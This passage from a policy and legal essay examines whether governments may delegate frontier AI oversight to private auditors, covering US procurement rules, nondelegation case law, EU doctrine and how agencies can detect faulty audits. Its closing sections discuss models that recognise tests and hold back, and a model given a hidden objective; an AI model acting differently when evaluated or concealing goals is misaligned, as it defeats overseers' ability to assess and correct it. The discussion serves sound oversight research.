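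Suppose two agencies receive the same 200-page report from a contractor recommending L4's release. At the first, two biologists repeat some of the tasks, notice that the contractor left out a laboratory step, and send the report back. At the second, a lawyer checks that every chapter is there and signs. Both agencies have the same contract and approval procedure, but at the second the contractor has made the decision to release L4.

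Whether an arrangement is lawful can therefore depend on who works at the agency. If the two biologists resign, the first agency's contract may begin to transfer an inherently governmental function even if its wording stays the same. This is a problem for AI oversight because governments look for outside auditors when the auditors know more than officials do. However, the letter requires officials to have only enough expertise to recognise a bad recommendation and choose something else, not as much as the contractor has.

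Some commenters wanted a third test, the "principal-agent" test. It would have reserved work for federal employees wherever the government's difficulty in controlling contractors could create serious risks. The office accepted that risk underlies the whole definition but rejected the test because it thought the test would probably not identify significantly different functions and could leave agencies more confused about what contractors may do.

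That prediction is less convincing for frontier AI than for ordinary contracting. Running a dangerous-capability test is fact-finding, so the two adopted tests allow contractors to do it. The principal-agent test might reserve it for officials if they couldn't detect a false result and the consequences could be catastrophic. An agency that applies only the adopted tests could therefore lawfully outsource a task it can't control well.

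### Closely associated and critical functions

Most of the work that private AI auditors want to do would fall into an intermediate category, functions "closely associated" with inherently governmental ones. These functions support inherently governmental work, and a contractor who performs them may begin to encroach on the official's decision. The letter's examples include drafting policy documents, providing inspection services, advising officials on what regulations mean, and doing work that gives the contractor access to confidential business information.

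Civilian agencies must give special consideration to using their own employees for this work. If they use a contractor, they must set the range of acceptable decisions in the contract, assign enough qualified staff to supervise the contractor, and deal with conflicts of interest. They must also make clear who did the work if outsiders might mistake the contractor for the government.

A critical function is one that an agency needs in order to carry out its mission and keep control of it. Contractors may perform critical functions, but the agency must have enough expertise to manage them and be able to continue the work if a contractor fails. The letter gives no general list of critical functions because they vary by agency. Testing frontier models is probably critical for CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation body, but not for the Department of Agriculture.

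The two categories cover different risks, and the same task can belong to both. If a contractor ran all of CAISI's biological tests, its reports might steer officials towards a particular decision, which is the concern with closely associated work. The contractor might also go bankrupt and leave CAISI unable to run those tests, which is the concern with critical work.

The Office of Federal Procurement Policy also recommends classifying the individual tasks within a function. When an agency chooses a supplier, for instance, awarding the contract is inherently governmental, preparing the technical evaluation is closely associated, and filing the documents is neither. Most of the eight oversight functions can be divided the same way.

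### Whether the rule still stands in 2026

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, also bans contracting out inherently governmental work. The ban was still in *Subpart 7.5* of the edition effective 13 March 2026, but the government is rewriting the FAR. Nearly all agencies have adopted temporary replacement texts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

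The replacement text, the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the ban and both lists of examples. It also requires a responsible official to state in writing, before the agency seeks bids, that none of the work is inherently governmental. Its lists differ from the letter's in places. For example, the letter reserves combat and the selection of grant recipients, which don't appear in the new text. But both texts reserve the approval of federal licensing actions and inspections, and leave inspection services open to contractors.

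OMB (2026) has since announced the first of three releases of proposed rules to make the rewrite permanent. One of them would move the inherently governmental provisions from Part 7 of the FAR to Part 37, which covers service contracts. The rewrite was unfinished on 1 October, when Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) reported that Kevin Rhodes had agreed to stay on in a limited role to help complete it.

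In the longer term, the proposals could cause the FAR's lists of examples to expire. Every FAR section that no statute requires would expire after four years unless the FAR Council renewed it, according to *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, by the law firm Schwabe. An expired section would stay in the regulation until the council removed it through rulemaking. The FAIR Act's definition is statutory and would survive, but it is unclear whether the lists would count as required by statute.

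The policy letter's current status is also uncertain. The replacement text doesn't cite it, so the ban doesn't depend on it. But the two tests and the passage on rubber stamps come from the letter, so anyone who plans to rely on them as current policy should first confirm with OMB that the letter is still in force.

### Plant employees and federal meat inspectors

Courts have considered a similar division of work in slaughterhouses. Two federal statutes require government inspectors to inspect livestock and poultry carcasses after slaughter. For decades, inspectors stood at fixed points along the line and examined each carcass by sight, touch and smell. In the mid-1990s, the Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service decided this was a poor use of inspectors. Their methods could not detect salmonella or E. coli, and plants had little reason to remove bad carcasses while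 federal staff did it for them.

The service designed a pilot in which plant employees would separate normal carcasses from abnormal ones. Federal inspectors would watch the employees and examine random samples of the carcasses they had passed. Testing began in three plants in September 1999. A group of inspectors, their union and the Community Nutrition Institute sued to stop the pilot.

In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2000), the D.C. Circuit considered a pilot program in which plant employees examined carcasses while government inspectors watched. The government argued that watching the employees counted as inspecting the carcasses. Judge Randolph compared this to calling umpires pitchers because they watch others throw baseballs. The statutes required government inspectors to decide for themselves whether meat was adulterated (unfit to eat, for example because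 of disease), but under the pilot, he wrote, they were "inspecting people not carcasses". The court reversed a lower court's ruling for the government.

The service then changed the pilot. It stationed federal inspectors at up to three points on each hog line to examine every head, carcass and set of internal organs, according to *Center for Food Safety v. Perdue*, a later district court case. Plant employees still made a first check, and other federal inspectors verified the plant's own controls. Any of the inspectors could stop the line, according to a lower-court decision also named *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman*. The D.C. Circuit upheld the new version in *American Fed'n of Gov't Employees v. Veneman* (2002) because federal inspectors personally examined each carcass. The court warned that permanent regulations might not fare the same way, and the losing union,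 AFGE, quoted that warning in *Court Okays Pilot Food Inspection Model for Now*.

The judges in 2000 were interpreting two meat and poultry statutes, not the procurement definition, so the ruling doesn't establish that private people may never inspect anything. It does show that a statute's wording matters. If a law required a federal official to assess L4's safeguards, the agency probably could not comply by supervising a private assessor. If the law required the official only to ensure that someone assessed them, supervision might be enough. The 2002 ruling suggests that a private first check is acceptable as long as officials also make the check that the statute assigns to them. This would be easier for AI in one respect, since there are far fewer frontier models to examine than hogs, although each model takes much longer.

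The service's original complaint also deserves some sympathy, because the statutes tied its inspectors to a method that could not find the most serious hazard. A legislature that reserves AI testing for officials could make the same mistake if it also specifies how they must test. It would do better to reserve the decision for officials and leave the testing method open.

### Where the rule stops

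The policy letter covers organisations that provide a product or service for an agency's direct benefit under a federal procurement contract. The rule would apply if CAISI paid a company to test L4, but not if Larkfield paid the same company to do the same tests to meet a statutory audit requirement, because that contract would be between two private parties. For the same reason, the rule does not cover the compliance auditors and IVOs that developers would hire under the FRONTIER Act. It does not apply to state governments or the European Union either.

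Even for federal contracts, the letter is guidance to agencies and gives nobody a right to sue. The meat inspectors won because they could rely on statutes, and those statutes stopped the agency from leaving the decision to employees of the regulated plants, who were not federal contractors at all. A legislature that wants officials to keep a particular AI decision should therefore write that into the AI law itself. (Constitutional doctrine sets separate limits on what a statute may give to private bodies.)

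The rule therefore applies only by analogy to auditors paid by developers. The analogy is strong with respect to the rule's purpose. The letter reserves important public decisions for officials who answer to the President and must obey the laws on federal employees' conduct, and it warns that contractors may not be motivated solely by the public interest. An auditor that depends on Larkfield for its fee is at least as concerning as a contractor paid by the government.

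The analogy is weaker where the auditor's opinion has no official effect. Anyone may publish a view on whether L4 is safe, and doing so exercises no government power. The distinction depends on the legal consequence of the opinion. An EU notified body that can keep a medical device off the market makes something very close to a binding decision. An IVO's unfavourable finding under the FRONTIER Act would not by itself stop a release, so it is more like advice, provided someone in government can evaluate it.

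### The eight functions under the tests

The table assumes the Commerce Department has hired a contractor for each task, so that the rule applies directly. The classifications come from applying the letter's tests and are not official rulings.

| Function | Nature of the function | Exercise of discretion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Meets the test | Meets the test | Inherently governmental | Rules bind private companies, and the letter reserves decisions on the content of regulations. A contractor may draft text and analyse options. |
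| Designing tests | Does not meet it | Does not meet it if officials approve the design | Closely associated | A contractor may choose methods. Choosing the pass mark is a policy decision, so officials must do that. |
| Running tests | Does not meet it | Does not meet it if the contract defines the task | Closely associated | This is fact-finding, similar to an inspection service, and it gives access to confidential information. |
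| Checking compliance | Does not meet it | Does not meet it if the requirements are specific | Closely associated | Comparing records with a written promise leaves limited room for choice. Only an official may make a binding finding of violation. |
| Judging adequacy | Meets it if the judgement itself permits or forbids a release | Meets it unless officials set limits and can reject the result | Inherently governmental as a decision; closely associated as a recommendation | It includes a value judgement about acceptable risk. |
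| Licensing auditors | Meets the test | Meets the test | Inherently governmental | The letter reserves the approval of federal licensing actions. A contractor may check an applicant's qualifications and methods. |
| Investigating incidents | Meets it for criminal investigations | Depends on whether the findings bind anyone | Inherently governmental for criminal investigations and binding findings of fault; otherwise closely associated | A contractor may reconstruct events from logs, but officials must direct any use of the government's power to compel evidence. |
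| Issuing orders or penalties | Meets the test | Meets the test | Inherently governmental | Orders and fines use sovereign power and significantly affect private property. |

Setting rules, licensing auditors and issuing orders stay with the government even if contractors do much of the preparation. Designing tests, running them and checking compliance can go to a contractor under close supervision. Judging adequacy is much harder to divide between the government and contractors than incident investigation, which divides fairly cleanly because officials can usually tell when they have moved from finding out what happened to deciding whom to punish.

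### Why the adequacy judgement is the hard case

Suppose tests show that L4's safeguards block 99% of dangerous biological requests. If users send 10,000 such requests a year, 100 get through. A biologist can estimate how many of those 100 answers would help someone make a weapon, but can't settle whether the public should accept the remaining danger. Applying the FRONTIER Act's benchmark requires that kind of value judgement, and the FAIR Act's definition of an inherently governmental function expressly includes value judgements made in deciding for the government.

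An agency could reduce the contractor's discretion with a numerical limit. If it required safeguards to block at least 99.9% of dangerous requests, L4 would fail, and the contractor would only have to measure and report compliance. The agency would have made the value judgement when it chose the figure. This is the cleanest solution where it works, but nobody can yet specify figures that reliably separate safe models from dangerous ones. A model might block 99.9% of the requests in a test and fail against an attack that the test's designers had not considered. If the agency lets the contractor take such attacks into account, the contractor regains some discretion.

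There is a good case for treating an auditor's opinion as ordinary expert advice if the official can reject it. The definition excludes opinions and recommendations, and an official would probably make a worse decision about L4 without them. But if the agency has no biologists and L4's release is two days away, the official can't evaluate the opinion in time, and the letter specifically tells agencies to consider whether time constraints undermine their power of final approval.

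An agency's failure to object can have the same effect as its signed approval. If L4 went on sale ten days after a favourable audit unless the agency objected, an agency without the staff to read the audit would never object, and the auditor would in practice decide every release. If the law also prevented the agency from acting later, the favourable audit would bind the government not to act, which the definition expressly covers.

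The letter's advice to divide functions into tasks only partly solves the problem. The contractor would estimate how much L4 helps a novice and how often its safeguards fail, and an official would decide whether the resulting risk is acceptable. But the estimates depend on choices too. An auditor that assumes attackers will try ten times will report a lower risk than one that assumes a thousand attempts, and either assumption may be defensible. The auditor should therefore report the assumptions that most affect its estimates and show how the results change under others. An official who receives only the word "adequate" can't see which choices produced it, and so can't make the independent evaluation that the letter requires.

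## Constitutional and treaty limits on private regulators

The rule on inherently governmental functions limits what agencies may hand to contractors. Congress could override it for AI with an ordinary statute, but that statute would still have to comply with the Constitution. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the federal government may not give governmental power to a private body unless that body stays subordinate to a public one. If Congress let an IVO keep Larkfield's L4 model off the market, Larkfield could ask a court to strike down the law under this doctrine.

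The private nondelegation doctrine has two constitutional bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), a briefing for Congress. The first is the separation of powers, under which the Constitution gives federal power to Congress, the President and the courts, so they may not pass it to outsiders. The second is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law. A company may be denied due process if its competitors write the rules it has to follow.

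### Who has the last word

The Supreme Court set the basic limits in two cases about coal. One federal statute required smaller producers to follow the minimum wages and maximum hours that the largest producers negotiated with mine workers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let private businesses regulate their own competitors.

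Congress then rewrote the law so that regional boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The producers on the boards had the same commercial interests as before, but the commission now set the prices.

The public body must have power over the substance of the private regulator's decisions. In 2020 Congress put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of rules on doping and racetrack safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's view. The Fifth Circuit, the federal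 appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022.

Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking power have accepted it, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's summary of the litigation. An AI agency would be in much the same position as the FTC before the amendment if it could check only whether an IVO had followed its own plan, not whether the IVO's conclusion was right.

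The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that telecommunications companies pay into to make service affordable across the country. A private non-profit forecasts the fund's expenses and the companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the forecasts to set what each company owes. The challengers objected that the FCC rubber-stamps the forecasts. The Court answered that it is enough if a private body's recommendations cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The FCC also appoints the non-profit's board, approves its budget and may revise its projections.

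This standard is much more lenient than the federal guidance on contractors, under which an official's signature counts for little if nobody at the agency can evaluate the work. An agency with no biologists might sign every IVO recommendation and still satisfy the Constitution. Because a law can pass the constitutional test and still leave the auditor in practical control, a government should treat that test as a minimum.

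### When the public body can step in

Courts disagree about whether an agency may review a private body's action only after it takes effect. FINRA, a private body that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tried to expel Alpine Securities through an expedited procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it, and would probably have put Alpine out of business. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit found that Alpine was likely to win its private nondelegation claim. The court let FINRA's hearing go ahead but barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed. The ruling was preliminary, concerned one severe penalty, and left most of FINRA's powers unchanged.

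The horseracing litigation has since produced a direct conflict. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and sue for injunctions. Anyone it punishes can ask an FTC judge to decide the case from scratch, and the FTC can then review that decision. But the penalty takes effect immediately unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held these enforcement powers unconstitutional because the Authority can use them "all without the FTC's say-so". The Congressional Research Service explains that the court considered review at the end of the process too late. The Authority needs no permission to open a case, the FTC cannot call one off, and a person under investigation may settle to avoid a worse outcome. The court also rejected a comparison with FINRA. FBT Gibbons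 notes that the SEC can enforce the rules itself, deregister FINRA and remove its directors, but the FTC has no such powers over the Authority.

Six months earlier, the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* had upheld the same provisions. The court pointed out that the FTC could write rules to limit the Authority's investigations, or even require the Authority to ask permission before every enforcement action. The two courts therefore differ over whether an agency's unused power to tighten its supervision counts as supervision. Because the challengers attacked the statute as a whole, both courts required them to show that it could never operate constitutionally, and only the Fifth Circuit found that they had. The Sixth Circuit left other questions for an actual enforcement case.

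The federal government sides with the Sixth Circuit. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) gives the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often. The Authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty. In the government's view, that penalty is only a recommendation, because an FTC judge can then watch the same video and decide independently.

The example is convincing for a short video, but an AI assessment is much harder to repeat. To decide afresh whether L4's safeguards are adequate, officials would need access to the model, the company's records and specialists who could interpret both. If that took four months and the IVO's decision applied in the meantime, Larkfield would lose four months of sales even if it won.

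The Supreme Court may settle the conflict. The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit have asked it to hear their case, and the federal government and the Authority have asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling. The requests were pending on 8 September 2026. The Fifth Circuit has suspended its decision for now. Anyone drafting an AI law should check whether the Supreme Court has acted since.

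### Applying the test to three kinds of auditor

These cases suggest that a law should be safe in any of these courts if a public body can review the private body's decisions, and reject or change them, before they bind anyone. If the public body can do this only after a decision takes effect, the result may depend on which court hears the case.

Some auditors only provide information, as in the annual compliance audit under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill. If the auditor reports that Larkfield broke its safety framework, Larkfield owes nothing as a result. The Attorney General would have to sue, and a court would decide whether there had been a violation. The auditor therefore has hardly any governmental power for an agency to supervise.

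The bill requires Larkfield to open its records to the auditor, but leaves public officials to enforce that duty. A law that let the auditor issue its own subpoenas or search Larkfield's offices would give it powers that the Fifth Circuit regards as executive, even if the auditor's final report had no legal effect.

Under the bill, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who alone can issue an emergency order. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement, and can reject the IVO's view. This closely resembles the advisory role that the Supreme Court accepted in *Consumers' Research*, and would probably survive a constitutional challenge even if the Secretary followed every referral.

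That would change if the law automatically suspended L4's release on referral until the Secretary reached a decision, because the IVO's finding would then bind Larkfield before any official had looked at it. The same problem could arise through regulation, since the bill requires the Under Secretary to make rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If those rules obliged Larkfield to do whatever its IVO recommended, the IVO would in effect be writing binding requirements for one company. The Under Secretary could avoid this by approving each requirement before it took effect.

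**An IVO whose certificate has legal effect.** A law that forbids Larkfield to release L4 without an IVO's certificate carries the greatest risk. If the IVO refuses, Larkfield cannot sell the model, and an appeal may come too late to help much. *Alpine* and the Fifth Circuit's 2026 ruling both give Larkfield a good argument against such a law. The Sixth Circuit might accept the scheme if an agency could review the refusal afresh and suspend it.

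Letting Larkfield release L4 during an appeal would solve the legal problem, but it would defeat the purpose of the certificate if the model were dangerous. A better statute would itself prohibit release until an official approves it, with the IVO's certificate as part of the evidence. Congress would then impose the delay, and an official would make the decision.

The Fifth Circuit accepted a comparable scheme in *Texas v. Rettig* (2021). A federal rule required private actuaries to certify payments in certain state health contracts under standards written by a professional board. The court upheld the rule because the federal health department had reviewed those standards and kept final authority over the contracts. For L4, the agency would similarly have to approve the IVO's methods and be free to disagree with its conclusion. If a certificate took effect because the agency had not responded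 within ten days, that would probably not count as the approval that *Consumers' Research* describes.

A certificate can also have legal effect without blocking anything, as in Dean Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from some lawsuits. Developers would have little reason to object, since certification is voluntary. But someone injured through misuse of L4 would lose a legal claim because a private body had approved the model. Defenders of the proposal could reply that Congress chose to limit those claims and the IVO only determines who qualifies. That reply is stronger if the law sets specific conditions for the certificate than if the IVO decides how much risk is acceptable.

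### The case for and against IVO laws

Published constitutional analysis of IVO laws is hard to find, so most of the arguments come from older disputes about private regulators. Volokh (2024) offers supporters of these laws the most helpful theory. He argues that a separate private nondelegation doctrine is "elusive, if not nonexistent". He divides the objections to delegation into three kinds: whether Congress may give a power away, whether the recipient may exercise it, and whether its use will be unjust. In his view, none of these objections rules out private delegation as such, and some of the doctrines behind them make it easier by exempting private bodies from certain constitutional requirements. On this account, a court should examine what an IVO does and how fairly, and should not object merely because the IVO is private.

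Opponents can cite Justices Alito and Thomas, who argued in separate opinions in 2015 that private parties may never exercise federal regulatory power. If a majority adopted that position, an IVO with a binding veto would be unconstitutional no matter how closely an agency supervised it afterwards. An IVO that only advises would be much safer legally, because the official who accepts its advice exercises the power.

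The due process argument depends on who controls the IVO. If one of Larkfield's competitors owned a large share of an IVO that could delay L4, Larkfield could rely on *Carter Coal*. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim about horseracing because the statute did not put financially interested people in charge of their competitors. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that IVOs be independent of the AI industry therefore helps the Act withstand a due process challenge, in addition to its practical value.

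Congress could avoid the private nondelegation problem by creating a public verification body. The Congressional Research Service describes a 1995 ruling that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government for First Amendment purposes. Congress had created Amtrak by statute to pursue governmental aims, and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A verification body built the same way would probably count as governmental, but an ordinary licensed company would be unlikely to. If the body were governmental, its leaders might be federal officers, whom the President or another authorised official must appoint.

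The federal separation of powers does not govern how a state divides its own authority, so it does not limit state IVO laws such as California's SB 813. The federal Constitution's due process guarantee does apply to them. State constitutions also limit private delegation, some more strictly than the federal Constitution does, so a design that is lawful in California could be unlawful in Texas.

### Official authority in the European Union

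The EU treaties give companies from one member state the right to set up and offer services in the others. Article 51 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes an exception for activities "connected, even occasionally, with the exercise of official authority". Governments have invoked this exception to defend restrictions on who may work as a private inspector, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted it narrowly since *Reyners* (1974), which required a direct and specific connection with official authority.

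In *Commission v Germany* and *Commission v Austria* (both 2007), the Court held that private bodies that inspect organic farms do not exercise official authority, because a public body actively supervises them and keeps final responsibility. It reached the same conclusion about vehicle inspection in *Commission v Portugal* (2009). A private garage that certifies a car as roadworthy essentially records the results of a technical test. It has little independence in its decisions, the state supervises it, and it cannot use force against a driver who disagrees. In *SOA Nazionale Costruttori* (2013), the Court extended this reasoning to Italian companies that certify whether building firms are qualified for public contracts.

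These rulings determine whether a state can exclude foreign inspectors without justifying the restriction under the ordinary rules of the single market. They do not set a general limit on what a state may delegate. They are still useful for AI because the Court, much like American judges, considers how much discretion the private body has and how closely the state supervises it. An auditor that measured whether L4 blocked 99.9% of dangerous requests would resemble the Portuguese garage. The comparison would be weak for an IVO that had to decide whether L4's benefits outweighed the risk of catastrophe, since no test result could settle that question.

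### The Meroni limit

*Meroni v High Authority* (1958) limits what EU institutions may delegate. The High Authority, a predecessor of the European Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment and won. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate broad discretion, because the recipient would then make policy in its place. The recipient must also meet the duties that bind the institution, such as giving reasons for decisions.

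The Court applied the principle less strictly in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). It let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in emergencies because legislation set detailed conditions for the ban. But that regulator is a public agency, so the ruling offers limited support for delegating similar powers to a private company.

For frontier models, *Meroni* supports the division of labour in the EU's AI Act. The Commission may appoint outside experts to test L4, and it can give them a precise method and check their results. It probably could not let them decide how much catastrophic risk Europeans should accept, or let them order Larkfield to withdraw the model. It is less clear how *Meroni* applies to notified bodies, which certify some high-risk AI products. EU legislation gives them their role and national authorities designate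 them, so the Commission is not delegating its own powers. Their certificates are easiest to defend where published standards leave them little discretion, as with car brakes. No comparable standards yet exist for judging whether a frontier model is safe enough.

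## Checking whether the state could detect a wrong audit

Constitutional law is concerned with whether a public official can overrule a private auditor. But an official can use that power to correct a mistake only if someone in government notices it. Suppose an auditor wrongly clears Larkfield's L4 model. An agency might find an error in a test score in an afternoon by rerunning the test, but it may never find an error in a judgement based on Larkfield's private records.

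### Why contractors cut what contracts leave out

"The Proper Scope of Government" (1997) is the standard economic account of this problem. In it, Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor, using prisons as their main example. Their answer depends on the aspects of quality that no contract can describe precisely enough for a court to enforce. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete.

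In a test of L4, the mechanism would work like this:

1. An agency pays a laboratory a fixed $2 million to test L4 for biological risk. The contract specifies 40 novices, 30 tasks and a delivery date.
2. The contract can't specify how hard the testers try to get around L4's safeguards, because nobody can write an enforceable clause that requires imagination.
3. The laboratory replaces its two best testers with junior staff, saves $300,000 and keeps all of it.
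4. The junior staff miss a serious weakness. The public bears the risk, although the laboratory has done everything the contract required.

In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, a contractor that spends effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* and does damage *b(e)* to quality. The best level of effort for society is where *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*, so that another dollar of effort saves one dollar more than the damage it does. The contractor doesn't bear the damage, so it continues until *c′(e) = 1* and cuts too much. A government employee needs permission to make the same cuts and keeps little of the saving, so has less reason to look for them.

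The model also supports using contractors in some cases, because a contractor that invents a better test can ask the government to pay more for it, while an employee with the same idea gets a smaller reward. In the model, contracting out is therefore better where new ideas matter and where contracts or competition can control harmful cost-cutting, while government provision is better where hidden cuts do great damage. Testing frontier AI models is a hard case because a careless test could contribute to a disaster, but test methods also go out of date within months, so new ideas matter.

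In one respect auditing is harder than the 1997 model allows. The model assumes that the government can see poor quality and merely can't prove it in court, so it could at least refuse to renew the contract. An agency that receives a clean report on L4 may be unable to tell whether the testers were excellent or idle. (If Larkfield is paying for the test, it may even prefer an idle one.)

### A three-step logic for choosing auditors

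Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at how other high-risk industries divide this work. They studied nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and also looked at the European rules for large online platforms. They split every audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and proposed three steps for deciding who should do each part.

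The first step is to ask how critical the work is. Four factors make it more critical:

- the audit uses sensitive information;
- checking whether the company conforms to the rules is costly;
- the risks are uncertain;
- people outside the company could suffer serious harm.

Public bodies were more involved where these factors were high. In aviation they help develop the audit, collect evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

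The second step is about efficiency, which matters more when criticality is low. The work can then go to whoever already has the staff, skills and access, or can acquire them most easily. The third step matches each part of the audit to a suitable auditor. The number of companies also affects the choice, because a public body can manage a few developers with a few models but needs private help with a large volume of audits.

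Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations of AI models, especially "grey-box" and "white-box" tests, in which the auditor sees some or all of the model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private auditors could do most governance audits, security audits and "black-box" tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

The researchers acknowledge that the evidence behind this sorting is limited. They describe who audits in each industry without measuring whether the audits work, so an industry could have divided the work badly for decades and still count as a precedent. They assume that a regime is effective when the auditor's characteristics suit the risk. Some of their measures are also rough. They judged the uncertainty of a risk partly by the length of the relevant technical standards, and its importance to the public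 by the number of Google News results.

The four factors are still useful because they identify where an undetected error would do the most harm. But the recommendation on governance audits seems to leave too much to private auditors. Other industries have well-established governance audits partly because companies there make commitments that an outsider can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many commitments were so vague that it was hard to tell whether the company had kept them. If Larkfield promises "appropriate" testing, the state can hardly show that an auditor was wrong about whether it complied.

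### Three kinds of evidence

The ease of detection depends more on the kind of evidence than on the subject of the audit.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. If an auditor reports that L4 scored 62% on one, an agency can do a back-check, repeating part of the audit to see whether the auditor reported truthfully. The agency needs the questions, the scoring method, the settings and the same version of L4. The report is probably honest if the agency gets 61%, but a result of 45% would need to be explained.

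The back-check can be small. If the agency repeats a random tenth of the tasks and the auditor invented the results of 20 of them, the agency has about an 88% chance of checking at least one invented result. But repeating a benchmark confirms only the score. If the questions are too easy, leave out an important skill or have leaked into L4's training data, the agency will reproduce the same misleading score. Old questions also become too easy for new models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

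Red-teaming is harder to check because the result depends on the people doing it. An official can easily confirm a successful attack by trying the instructions the team used to defeat L4's safeguards, but has nothing to try if the team found no way through. If 300 attempts all fail, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that attempts *of that kind* succeed less than about 1% of the time, but can't infer from this what a more skilful attacker would achieve. The state can therefore correct a red team's false alarm more easily than its false reassurance, which is far more dangerous.

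An agency can learn more by paying a second team to attack the same model without seeing the first team's results. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and four of them are the same. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate animal populations, and the same calculation (10 × 8 ÷ 4) suggests 20 weaknesses in total, of which the teams have found 14. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the weaknesses that are hardest to find. Even so, if the second team found many weaknesses that the first had missed, the agency would have reason to think the first team's search was far from complete.

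Judgements based on internal documents are the hardest evidence to check. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued, partly from a survey of staff who used Claude Opus 4.6, that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the survey's sample too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

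An official could not have reached that verdict by repeating a calculation, because METR had to decide how much to rely on a weak survey, what other evidence to include and how to weigh it. Another competent reviewer could have weighed the evidence differently, so disagreement between two reviewers wouldn't prove that either was careless.

| Evidence | How an agency could check it | What could still go unnoticed |
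|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Rerun a random sample of the tasks | The benchmark measures the wrong thing |
| Red-team exercise | Replay successful attacks; hire a second team | Attacks that neither team thought of |
| Judgement from internal documents | Read the same documents with its own experts | Missing documents; a defensible but mistaken weighing of the evidence |

### Tests that the model recognises

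All of these checks become weaker if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of evaluations from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the evaluation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

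If L4 recognises a biological test and holds back, it will probably do the same when the agency repeats the test as a back-check. The two scores will match, and the agency will conclude that the auditor was right. Repeating a test can expose an auditor who lied about the result, but to detect that the model held back, the agency would need a different kind of test, such as one built from records of real use.

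Results also depend on how much access the testers have. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send the model questions did not. If the second team had been the official auditor, it could have truthfully reported finding nothing.

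Outside investigators can face tight restrictions even after a serious incident. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation of the Hugging Face hack, over six days in OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

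These problems combine in METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may move on to the next generation before anyone outside has examined the current one.

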